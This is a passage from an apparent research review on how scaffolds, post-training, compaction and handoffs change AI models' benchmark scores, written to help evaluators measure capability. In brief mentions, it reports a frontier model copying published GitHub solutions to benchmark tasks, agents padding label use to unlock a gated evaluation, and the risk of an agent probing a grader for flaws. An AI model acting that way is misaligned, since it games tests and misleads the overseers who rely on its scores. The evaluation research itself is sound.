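These are scores on SWE-bench Verified. The post-trained models ran in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold, without the opening steps, so Qin's team treats the comparison as descriptive rather than as a measurement of what post-training adds. The Qwen result fits the view that training mostly reveals ability, because the base model solved more tasks in eight attempts than the post-trained model did in one. MiMo's base model fell well short of its post-trained model in eight attempts, but its score was still rising and might have caught up with more attempts.

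Much of the difference in behaviour was in how consistently the models followed through on a task. After post-training, the share of MiMo's runs that ended with no change to the code fell from 34.7% to 1.6%, and the share in which it explicitly submitted its work rose from 26.8% to 89.0%. Both base models revised their code after a failed test about 30% of the time, and the post-trained versions did so roughly twice as often.

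Base models now also receive some agent training. Qin and colleagues tested their own model at several points before post-training. By the end of the second stage, 97% of its tool calls were valid, but it solved only 10.2% of the tasks. In the third stage, which added records of agents at work and a longer context window, the score rose to 27.3%. A study that starts from a recent base model may therefore miss gains from earlier agent training.

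### Which gains count as elicitation?

If training only makes existing solutions more reliable, its whole effect is elicitation, and the untrained agent's score understated what the model could do. An evaluator could then estimate an upper limit on the gain from training by giving the untrained model many attempts at each task. Current methods don't reach that limit. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, trained models' single-attempt scores were still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts.

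If training adds ability, the low score was accurate for the model before that training. The gain counts toward the elicitation gap only if E, the set of setups the evaluator allows, includes that much training. For the robot-sorting puzzles, the evidence suggests a gap close to zero if E is limited to prompts and tools, but the gap is 100 points if E includes staged reinforcement learning.

Most training runs probably both elicit existing abilities and add new ones. In the Nebius experiment, the rise from 11.4% to 20.5% looks like elicitation, since the model learned from its own successes and stopped misformatting commands. The later rise to 39.0% is harder to classify. The share of tasks solved in at least one of ten attempts also rose, from 43.0% to 58.4%, but ten attempts are too few to show that the earlier model couldn't have solved the additional tasks. METR's 2024 result has the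 same problem, because METR ran most tasks once and those in small families three times. Nobody can tell from so few runs how many of the tasks GPT-4 solved after post-training were already within the base model's reach.

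## How much does the software around a model change its score?

Anyone who can use a model can put new software, called a scaffold, around it, while training the model further takes money and usually access to its weights. If scaffolds account for much of the elicitation gap, the gap should be cheap to close. Published comparisons differ on how much scaffolds matter. In one, a new scaffold nearly doubled a model's score, but in another, two of the most heavily engineered coding scaffolds did no better than simple general ones.

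### Three scaffolds on one set of questions

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require a general assistant to search the web, read files and reason through several steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Each model attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds.

ReAct is a plain loop in which the model reasons, acts, sees the result and repeats. Planner-Actor-Rater gives the same model three roles: it writes a plan, carries out the steps with tools, and then judges the answer, sending the work back if necessary. In Planner-then-Executor, the model writes a plan without tools, and a fresh run of the same model follows it. The table gives accuracy on Level 2. The figures in brackets exclude runs lost to a software defect, which affected only the Claude models.

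| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus lost 43 of its 258 runs under Planner-Actor-Rater, and none under ReAct, to a defect in which Anthropic's service returned an error code that Anthropic's software library could not read. The main analysis counted the lost runs as wrong answers, which put Opus's best and worst scaffolds 14 points apart. Leaving those runs out widens the gap to 28 points, but assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. If all 43 had succeeded, the gap would be 31 points. The defect affected runs in which the software had already cut earlier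 web addresses from a long history. These runs may have involved harder questions than average, so the true gap could be somewhat below 28 points.

The scaffolds also differed in their tools. Planner-Actor-Rater and Planner-then-Executor both had a search tool and a text editor, while the ReAct baseline had a web browser instead of the search tool and no editor. Starace had planned to give all three the same tools and lists the difference as a limitation. With Opus, the two scaffolds with identical tools scored within 1 to 4 points of each other, so nearly all of the gap is between the baseline and the other two, and better tools may explain it just as well as better planning does. Baseline runs averaged 22 tool calls on Level 2, compared with 6 to 9 for the others, which would be consistent with the browser being a clumsier way to use the web.

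Results from other models are cleaner evidence that scaffold structure matters. With identical tools and no defective runs, Gemini scored 11 points higher under Planner-then-Executor than under Planner-Actor-Rater, while Haiku scored 20 points lower. Haiku may have planned poorly because it had not yet seen any search results, and no step reviewed its answer at the end.

Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, because its cost had varied unpredictably in pilot runs. A separate planning step may partly replace that reasoning. If so, the gap would be smaller with reasoning switched on, as people normally use these models.

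### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-based project, measures the accuracy and cost of many models on several agent benchmarks. It typically tests a model both in a general scaffold, in which the model writes Python code for every action, and in one built for the benchmark. In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the leaderboard's results for 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so changing the scaffold can sometimes cut costs as much as two years of progress in models.

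They also fitted a regression that predicted accuracy from cost and benchmark, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold as a predictor improved the fit more than adding the model did. This doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models overall, because expensive models tend to be better, so holding cost fixed already removes part of the difference between models. Most of the scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from that of its benchmark.

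Gundlach and colleagues describe the work as a first pass and name several weaknesses. They measured nearly everything against one general scaffold, and a weaker baseline would have made every alternative look better. The specialised scaffolds may be too closely tailored to their own benchmarks to work well on others. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the researchers' guidance.

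A later analysis of the same leaderboard, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), does not support ranking scaffolds above models. It used the outcomes of 29,923 individual runs instead of average scores and did not hold cost fixed. It found about even odds that models vary more than scaffolds, but an 84% probability that success on a particular task depends more on the scaffold than on the model. A new scaffold can therefore help with some tasks and hurt on others while the average barely moves. An evaluator who compares only averages would miss that the model completed tasks with the new scaffold that it had failed with the old one.

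Scaffolds can also change which model comes out ahead. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues found that two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order when both moved from the general scaffold to a specialised one. Hardy and colleagues measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The Online Mind2Web value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.58.

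### A 36-point jump on CORE-Bench

On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The leaderboard's team first reported 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, its standard scaffold for this benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, then ran the model in Claude Code and got 78%. The team checked his result and published an account in December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. According to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the total cost also fell, from $169 to $87.

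Carlini also found errors in the scoring. To allow for small random variations, the team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within the range those runs implied. When the code gave the same result every time, the range had no width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. The team reviewed the model's answers by hand, accepted them on eight tasks, and dropped another task because its data was no longer online. After these changes, the score rose to 95%.

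Only the rise from 42% to 78% came from changing the scaffold, and the remaining rise to 95% came from correcting the test. The team's account gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so comparing its 42% with Claude Code's 95% would overstate what Claude Code added. The errors in the test went unnoticed when the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form.

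Three other Claude models also ran in both scaffolds. The table converts the leaderboard's percentages into tasks solved out of 45, before the corrections.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 21 | +6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23 | 19 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 35 | +16 |

Each figure comes from a single run of the benchmark. Luck could easily produce a difference of four tasks, so Opus 4.1 may not be worse in Claude Code. A difference of 16 tasks is far too large to attribute to luck. To explain the jump, the team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

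### Claude Code and Codex against simple scaffolds

In February 2026 METR published a test of the same model and scaffold that found a very different result. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Critics had suspected that its estimates were too low because it uses its own general scaffolds instead of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which professional programmers use every day.

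METR's two scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. Before each action, Triframe uses one run of the model to give advice, several others to propose actions, and a further set to rate the proposals. It then takes the highest-rated action. Codex is closer to ReAct. It runs a single loop but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code is also mainly a loop, though it can start subagents to search code or plan. Both commercial scaffolds have much longer instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and their makers have tuned them for their own models.

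METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5, then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold scored higher. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, roughly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, a result that favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements from the commercial scaffolds either.

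The percentages show how consistently one scaffold beats the other, not by how much. A result near 50% could also come from a test too imprecise to detect a moderate gain. METR rightly concludes only that the choice of scaffold does not make a huge difference to these models' time horizons.

METR checked whether it had handicapped the commercial scaffolds. It read transcripts from tasks where those scaffolds had done much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers for containing extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also checked whether the agents had run short of tokens. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at the limit of 8 million tokens per task, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed in preliminary results.

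Some of the remaining failures came from using products built for conversation in a test that had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do further work. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes finished every item on its plan and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. METR thinks that extra instructions not to give up early could have produced moderately better scores. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might do better in Codex, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double.

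This result counts against Alfour's argument that coding agents succeed mainly because of their scaffolds. If Claude Code adds little to a simple loop on tasks that an agent does alone, then years of similar engineering might also add little to computer-use or business agents that already have a sound basic scaffold.

### Testing the explanations

The gain from a better scaffold depends on the scaffold it replaces. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 paper on reporting standards, cites differences of up to nearly 48 points for a single model on similar coding tasks from the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. In figures collected by Guo and colleagues for the full benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 77.6% in OpenHands, a full-featured one. Anthropic reported 80.9%. Since a minimal scaffold can come this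 close to the best score, a difference of nearly 48 points most likely means that one of the leaderboard's scaffolds was badly suited to the job.

The CORE-Bench result is also consistent with a weak baseline. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 solved fewer tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, which would be odd if the scaffold weren't limiting either model. METR used stronger baselines, comparing each commercial scaffold with whichever of ReAct and Triframe had worked better for the model in preliminary measurements. This was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

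Some of this variation is between scaffolds that are all called ReAct, because the name describes a loop and not a particular program. METR's ReAct matched Claude Code, but Starace's came last for Opus on Level 2. ReAct also came last for all three models in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which compared four scaffolds on customer-service tasks from τ-bench. One model's scores differed by up to 27 points between scaffolds. But each scaffold had one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so 27 points is four tasks, and the paper estimates the noise from a single attempt at about two tasks.

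**Broken or unequal tools** alone can produce large differences in scores. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to train small language models, then scored those models on seven benchmarks. It compared the developers' own scaffolds with OpenCode, an open-source scaffold that works with many models.

| Model | Developer's scaffold (three runs) | OpenCode (one run) |
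|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% in Codex | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% in Gemini CLI | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% in Claude Code | 17.3% |

The small models scored 7.5% before any training, so GPT-5.1 Codex Max achieved almost nothing in OpenCode. On two of the seven benchmarks, its average was the same as the untrained models' score. This suggests that many runs produced either no usable trained model or one that failed the researchers' check for cheating, since both outcomes receive the untrained score. If GPT-5.1 Codex Max had worked only slightly less well in OpenCode, it would more likely have produced smaller gains on all seven benchmarks. Gemini's 3-point difference is only a little larger than the variation between its repeated runs.

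Small faults in a scaffold can be hard to notice. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revised set of 642 software tasks, reports that two open-source scaffolds would not install on some test machines until the researchers added missing system software. The same scaffolds gave agents a different version of a programming tool from the one the grader used, which caused 13 runs to fail. An evaluator who had not investigated would have blamed the model for those failures.

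Tools can also raise a score by letting a model copy solutions. While preparing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model with internet access had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. After they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites scores for Opus 4.5 on the original SWE-bench Pro of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. If only one of those scaffolds allowed web access, part of the 9.5-point difference could come from copying, and that part would not count toward the elicitation gap.

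**Scores on tasks that suit a command line**, such as software repair, depend less on the scaffold. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in mini-swe-agent, which has only a command line, and in Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next.

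The type of task cannot fully explain how much the scaffold matters. CORE-Bench also consists largely of installing and running code, yet the 36-point jump occurred there. Scaffolds can also have small effects outside programming. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on investment-banking work in three open-source scaffolds. The scaffold had a modest effect on the quality of the work, and none of the three was consistently best. All three were mature general-purpose programs, so none was likely to be a very weak baseline.

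**Training with one scaffold** is the explanation that would matter most to independent evaluators. Ronacher suspected it in the case of Claude's editing tools. Gundlach and colleagues think developing models and scaffolds together could give Anthropic an advantage that outsiders cannot easily copy, but they say their data cannot show whether it already does. If they are right, even a well-built third-party scaffold would understate the ability of a model trained this way.

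Most of the evidence suggests that Opus 4.5 does not generally depend on Claude Code. It gained nothing from Claude Code in METR's test or in *PostTrainBench*, so its large gain on CORE-Bench more likely reflects a problem with CORE-Agent. METR's earlier trial suggests the same for OpenAI, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was made for Codex but did about as well in METR's scaffolds. That model's collapse in OpenCode looks more like a specific incompatibility. Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in a plain ReAct scaffold with a working command line would help settle the matter. A score near 78% would suggest that CORE-Agent is weak, while one near 42% would be evidence of something special about Claude Code.

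Most of the large gains therefore seem to come from replacing a scaffold that restricted the model, and a sound basic scaffold achieves most of the possible gain in coding. This offers only limited reassurance about other domains, where the evaluator's scaffold may be the only one. Running a second scaffold, preferably one written by somebody else, is an easy check. Starace also recommends running at least one alternative.

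Scaffolds affect token use and running time more consistently than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, for scores 1.5 points apart. In *BankerToolBench*, the scaffold also substantially affected running time. An evaluator with a fixed budget can use the savings for longer runs or more attempts, so an efficient scaffold may raise scores even if it makes no difference when tokens are plentiful.

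### Do stronger models depend less on scaffolds?

Starace predicted before the experiment that scaffolds would make less difference to the most capable models. A stronger model might plan, check its work and recover from errors without software to prompt it. Once the defective runs were removed, the Claude models fitted this prediction on Level 1, where the spread between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2 the spread was 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, varied the most. In a statistical test across all five models, scaffold effects differed between models, but not in the direction Starace predicted.

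Differences in room for improvement may explain part of this pattern. Opus already answered 83% of the Level 1 questions in the baseline scaffold, which left little for a better scaffold to add, but it started at 56% on Level 2. GPT-5.5 started at 76% on Level 2 and had a spread of only 6 points, though Gemini started at 69% and had a spread of 17 points. Comparing the best and worst of three scaffolds also inflates every spread somewhat.

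In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling, the weakest of the three models, had by far the largest spread in scores. This fits the prediction, but the other two models were close to the maximum score, so their scores had less room to vary. Inkling's failures fell by 47% from its worst scaffold to its best, while Kimi K3's fell by 42%, from about 26 tasks to 15. GLM-5.3's fell by only 21%, from 28 to 22. By this measure, a strong model can depend on its scaffold almost as much as a weak one, but an evaluator will see this only on tasks hard enough for the strong model to fail.

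A scaffold that helps one model can also hurt a later, better one. The leaderboard team suspects that this happened with CORE-Agent's detailed instructions. An evaluator who keeps one scaffold for years to compare successive models may therefore measure the newest ones least accurately. A structure that suits a strong model can also hurt a weaker one, as Haiku's poor results with Planner-then-Executor show. Gundlach and colleagues consider whether future models may build whatever tools they need as they go, leaving scaffolds with little to add, but they think scaffolds are more likely to stay as important as they are now or become more so.

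## What do task decomposition, memory and persistence add on long tasks?

A simple loop of reasoning and acting works well in coding, but runs that last for hours put more strain on it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that an agent averages several hundred thousand tokens per run on PostTrainBench and on ProgramBench, where it rebuilds a program from scratch. Many models can't take in that much at once. The scaffold then has to determine what information the model keeps, and sometimes also when the work ends and which agent continues it.

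### How long runs go wrong

The most obvious problem is that the agent's history outgrows the context window. Performance can decline well before that point, according to *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking agents' summaries, so many agent systems start compacting the history early. If a scaffold just deletes the oldest messages, the agent may repeat experiments because it can no longer see their results.

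Early errors also persist. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) describes an agent that has to compute monthly returns for the S&P 500 from a file listing each date's member companies in one comma-separated string. If the agent reads only the first company in each row, it produces a normal-looking table that tracks one stock. No error prompts the agent to check the table, so every later step builds on the mistake.

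An agent can also lose track of its goal. Its instructions are usually at the start of the history, where they are the first to be deleted, and a summary may omit part of them. The agent may also stop too soon. *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, by Fulcrum, a research group that studies long-running agents, reports that frontier models improved when their budget allowed more feedback but by default left part of that budget unused.

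### What the remedies change

When an agent's history outgrows its context window, compaction shortens it by summarizing. In the version *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the agent continues from the summary and its last few steps. Pruning is a milder method that clears old tool results but keeps a record of which tools the agent called.

A handoff ends the run and starts a fresh copy of the model in the same workspace, with the files and a summary from the previous agent. The new agent has not concluded that the work is finished, so a handoff can counter early stopping as well as context overflow. The summary can still pass on a wrong assumption.

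Subagents keep intermediate material out of the main agent's history. An agent comparing ten suppliers could send a subagent to each supplier's website and receive ten short reports. The main agent can then keep track of its goal more easily, but it can't notice anything the reports leave out.

A separate planning step is meant to reduce early errors by making the model state its inputs and assumptions before acting on them. The plan also gives later steps a written goal. A bad plan lowers performance, as it did for Haiku with one of the planner scaffolds on GAIA.

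### What a summary loses

Salle's team tested compaction by changing only that part of the OpenCode scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of a million tokens, scored similarly whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run on average at the lower threshold and no more than about twice at the higher one. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, did worse with early compaction on PaperBench, where agents replicate machine-learning papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. Each of these figures comes from two runs on each of three papers, so the test could detect only large effects.

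No other compaction method beat having the model write a plain summary. Saving the full history to a file, where the agent could look up anything the summary omitted, did not improve scores and lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to about 0.24. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before it wrote the summary cut GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt Opus's. Evaluators can't assume that a compaction method that works for one model will work for another.

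Task scores don't reflect everything that compaction loses. ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no solution derived from the original. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these rules, and by the tenth compaction about two were missing. In records of real users working with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues explain that benchmarks usually have a fixed goal and let the agent save its progress on disk, so it can reread its own files to recover most of what a summary omits. It can't recover a constraint that a customer mentioned once in conversation, because that constraint isn't recorded anywhere else. Good results in coding may therefore overstate how well the same compaction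 would work for an agent that deals with people.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes successful long runs, replaces the history with a summary partway through, and checks whether the agent can still finish. Across twelve frontier models, it found that summaries could distort the state of the task as well as omit information. *CompactionRL* found that success rates differed greatly when the same acting model relied on summaries written by different models. To address this, it includes the summaries in reinforcement learning, so that a model practises writing them as well as doing the rest of the task.

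### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

How a harness manages a model's history can greatly affect the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, which rewards solving puzzles in few actions compared with human players. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

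OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later made a similar comparison. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September 2026, gives results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations.

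| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

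The best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Extra reasoning helped a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter harness, perhaps because a model that keeps its conclusions doesn't have to derive them again. For the game and effort combinations that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

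The Provider Adapter gave Astra no rules or solutions. It preserved only information from the model's own play, so the improvement counts as part of the elicitation gap for any budget E that allows the provider's ordinary settings. Neither organisation published separate scores for retained reasoning and compaction, so how much each contributed is unknown.

ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare models from different companies. News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW had also printed the comparison, which it later corrected in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even a shared harness can favor some models. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning available, so removing it may lower their scores more than those of a model that has learned to keep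 thorough notes.

OpenAI's two settings also left much room for improvement. Rodionov ran a general agent using GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort in Codex, with a file system and Python. It averaged 89.6% on the 25 public games, 51 points above OpenAI's result, although the setups differed in several other ways. He then had a script restart lost games instead of leaving that to the agent. The agent's instructions already included the rule the script followed, but adding the script closed 34% to 60% of the remaining gap to a specialised agent across four configurations.

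More history can lower a model's score. In Rodionov's maze tests, GPT-5.5 scored 2 to 9 points lower when it was given seven tutorial mazes before the real one. The same tutorials raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 2 points at its second-highest effort setting and had mixed effects at the highest.

### Learning a hidden judge's preferences

Fulcrum designed a task in which persistence matters and progress is easy to measure. An agent writes instructions for a second model that composes poems. A judge scores the poems against a hidden rubric, and each score uses one label from a fixed budget. The agent can test as many versions of its instructions as the budget allows, then submits one for a final evaluation on new topics. Scores are scaled by the gap between instructions written without guidance and instructions written with access to the rubric.

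A follow-up study in June 2026 used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent and tried to raise its scores without telling it anything about the rubrics. The study split performance into efficiency, which is how much the score improves per label, and propensity, which is how much of the budget the agent uses before it stops. For example, a hypothetical agent that gains 0.05 per thousand labels and stops after 4,000 would improve its score by 0.2. Doubling either its efficiency or the number of labels it uses would double that gain, as long as returns did not diminish.

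Generic advice mostly affected efficiency. The advice was that the task was learnable and that agents should make controlled comparisons and vary their hypotheses. With a budget of 10,000 labels, agents given this advice finished with higher scores and used fewer labels, but they used about 1.3 times as many tokens.

Pushing the agent to use more of its label budget worked badly. One scaffold refused to unlock the final evaluation until the agent had used 95% of its labels. Agents complied by rerunning large batches of earlier instructions, which taught them little. Another scaffold answered every submission with a request to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent wrote that it had run out of ideas or reached a plateau, then kept replying without buying more labels. On average, more than half the budget went unused. More labels help only if the agent uses them to test something new, and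 neither scaffold gave it a reason to do that.

Agents did much better when their context was refreshed, and the two versions that did this reached the highest scores. In the handoff version, each submission ended the current agent and started a new one with a summary and all the saved evaluation results. The other version compacted the history every 40,000 tokens. Handoffs combined with the generic advice roughly doubled the default score at every budget tested.

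Resets helped even when agents already used nearly all their labels. The researchers divided 1,000 labels equally among five agents run in succession. This raised the final score and used about 2.4 times as many tokens as advice alone. Progress per token was about the same as before, so the resets seem to have made the model work longer without making its thinking more productive. As with Rodionov's changed instruction, a fixed token budget might remove much of the gain.

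The study used only one kind of artificial task, with five hidden judges. Opus 4.6 also played the judge, which might have made the preferences easier for an Opus agent to guess. A test with GPT-5.5 as the agent reduces that worry, because adding a short statement that the task was learnable, with no other change, raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412.

### Would a real user know that the task is learnable?

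Besides an instruction to keep trying, the statement included the information that near-perfect instructions existed and would score about 9 on the judge's scale, and that a score around 4 was far from the best. Without this information, an agent stuck at 4 can't tell whether its instructions are poor or the judge is harsh.

Somebody who asks an agent to speed up a database rarely knows how much faster it could get. For that user, the rise from 0.133 to 0.412 probably overstates what a better prompt would achieve, since part of the rise depends on having that knowledge. Other users do know, for example because a competitor has already reached the target. A user could also tell the agent that a better solution exists without knowing whether it does. If it doesn't, the agent might waste the rest of its budget or start looking for flaws in the scoring.

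A safety evaluator asks instead whether the model could do the task at all. The higher score is the better estimate of that ability, because the statement revealed nothing about what the judge liked and GPT-5.5 still had to discover that itself. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving some agents the same encouragement without the numbers, and by testing the full statement on tasks where it is false. Handoffs also helped without this hint, so the doubling for Opus does not depend entirely on it.

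### Planning, running and verifying

Chen and Arifuzzaman tested whether an agent misses problems in raw data because it can't detect them or because it hasn't been told to look for them. Their benchmark has ten groups of data-preparation tasks with hidden problems such as mismatched units and incomplete coverage. The score depends on whether the agent produces correct data and warns about the problems.

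They put four stages around an ordinary agent. The first reads the task and writes down the goals, the likely input files and the points the answer should cover. The agent then does the work, and may depart from the plan if the data contradicts it. Next, the model reviews the answer and an automatic check tests its format. If the answer fails, a final stage sends corrections back for another attempt or flags the case for a human.

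Claude Haiku 4.5's mean score rose from 0.71 to 0.90 with the extra stages, above the 0.82 that the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored without them. Planning accounted for 57% of the gain and the retry for only 6%. The reviewer received the finished answer and the format check results but ran no tests on the data, so it was unlikely to catch a plausible table built on a wrong assumption.

Another 48% came from accepting answers in more formats. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some tasks got worse.) In 15% of its ordinary runs, Haiku had submitted an acceptable answer inside one extra layer of formatting, and the software had rejected it. Fixing this is more like correcting a grader than eliciting ability. Chen and Arifuzzaman rescored the ordinary runs with the tolerant method, but they could recover only some of the old answers, so they put the corrected baseline between 0.74 and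 0.84. The other changes therefore added between 0.06 and 0.16.

Planning did not help two weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stopped after about two steps when it had no plan and acted without clear direction when it had one. GPT-4o-mini filled its context window with tool results before it could submit a clean answer, a problem that planning does not address.

### When extra agents don't help

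The best-known success for subagents comes from Anthropic. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recounts that a Claude Opus 4 agent leading several Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. The approach worked especially well on questions that need several independent searches at once. Outsiders can't check an internal test, and a team of agents can do better simply because it uses more computation.

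Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how much more. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each agent reads the others' latest answers. If answers make up a share r of the tokens in a basic call, the debate costs as much as

**k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r**

independent attempts by one agent. Five agents debating for two rounds, with r at one half, use as many tokens as 20 single attempts. Comparing that debate with one attempt gives the team a large advantage.

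His audit of nine studies found that the advantage often explains the result. In one, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a five-agent debate was right 71.5% of the time. A simple majority vote among the same five agents before they debated reached 74.7%, so the discussion made the answers worse. Across the audit, teams scored about 4 points below single agents that could take several samples or had the same budget as the team. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that one agent matched or beat a team with the same number of reasoning tokens. It suggests that agents lose information when they pass messages to each other.

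Most of this evidence comes from questions that every agent can read in full. Splitting a long task among agents keeps each history short, which might favor teams, but *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that on tasks with sustained interaction, coordination overhead and the spread of errors between agents dominate. A single agent can see everything that has happened so far, at least until its context window fills up. In the hidden-judge study, researchers also tried a manager that divided the label budget among subagents and reviewed their experiments. It brought no improvement, though they caution that more work on the design might have changed that.

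## Do computer-use benchmarks understate models?

When an agent works through a graphical interface, each step begins with the scaffold taking a screenshot. The model picks an action and gives the coordinates of a point on the screen, and the scaffold moves the mouse there and clicks. After a short pause for the screen to update, the scaffold takes another screenshot. The best-known benchmark for such agents, *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024), consists of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Each task starts from a saved state of a virtual computer, and a script checks the final state to decide whether the agent succeeded (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026).

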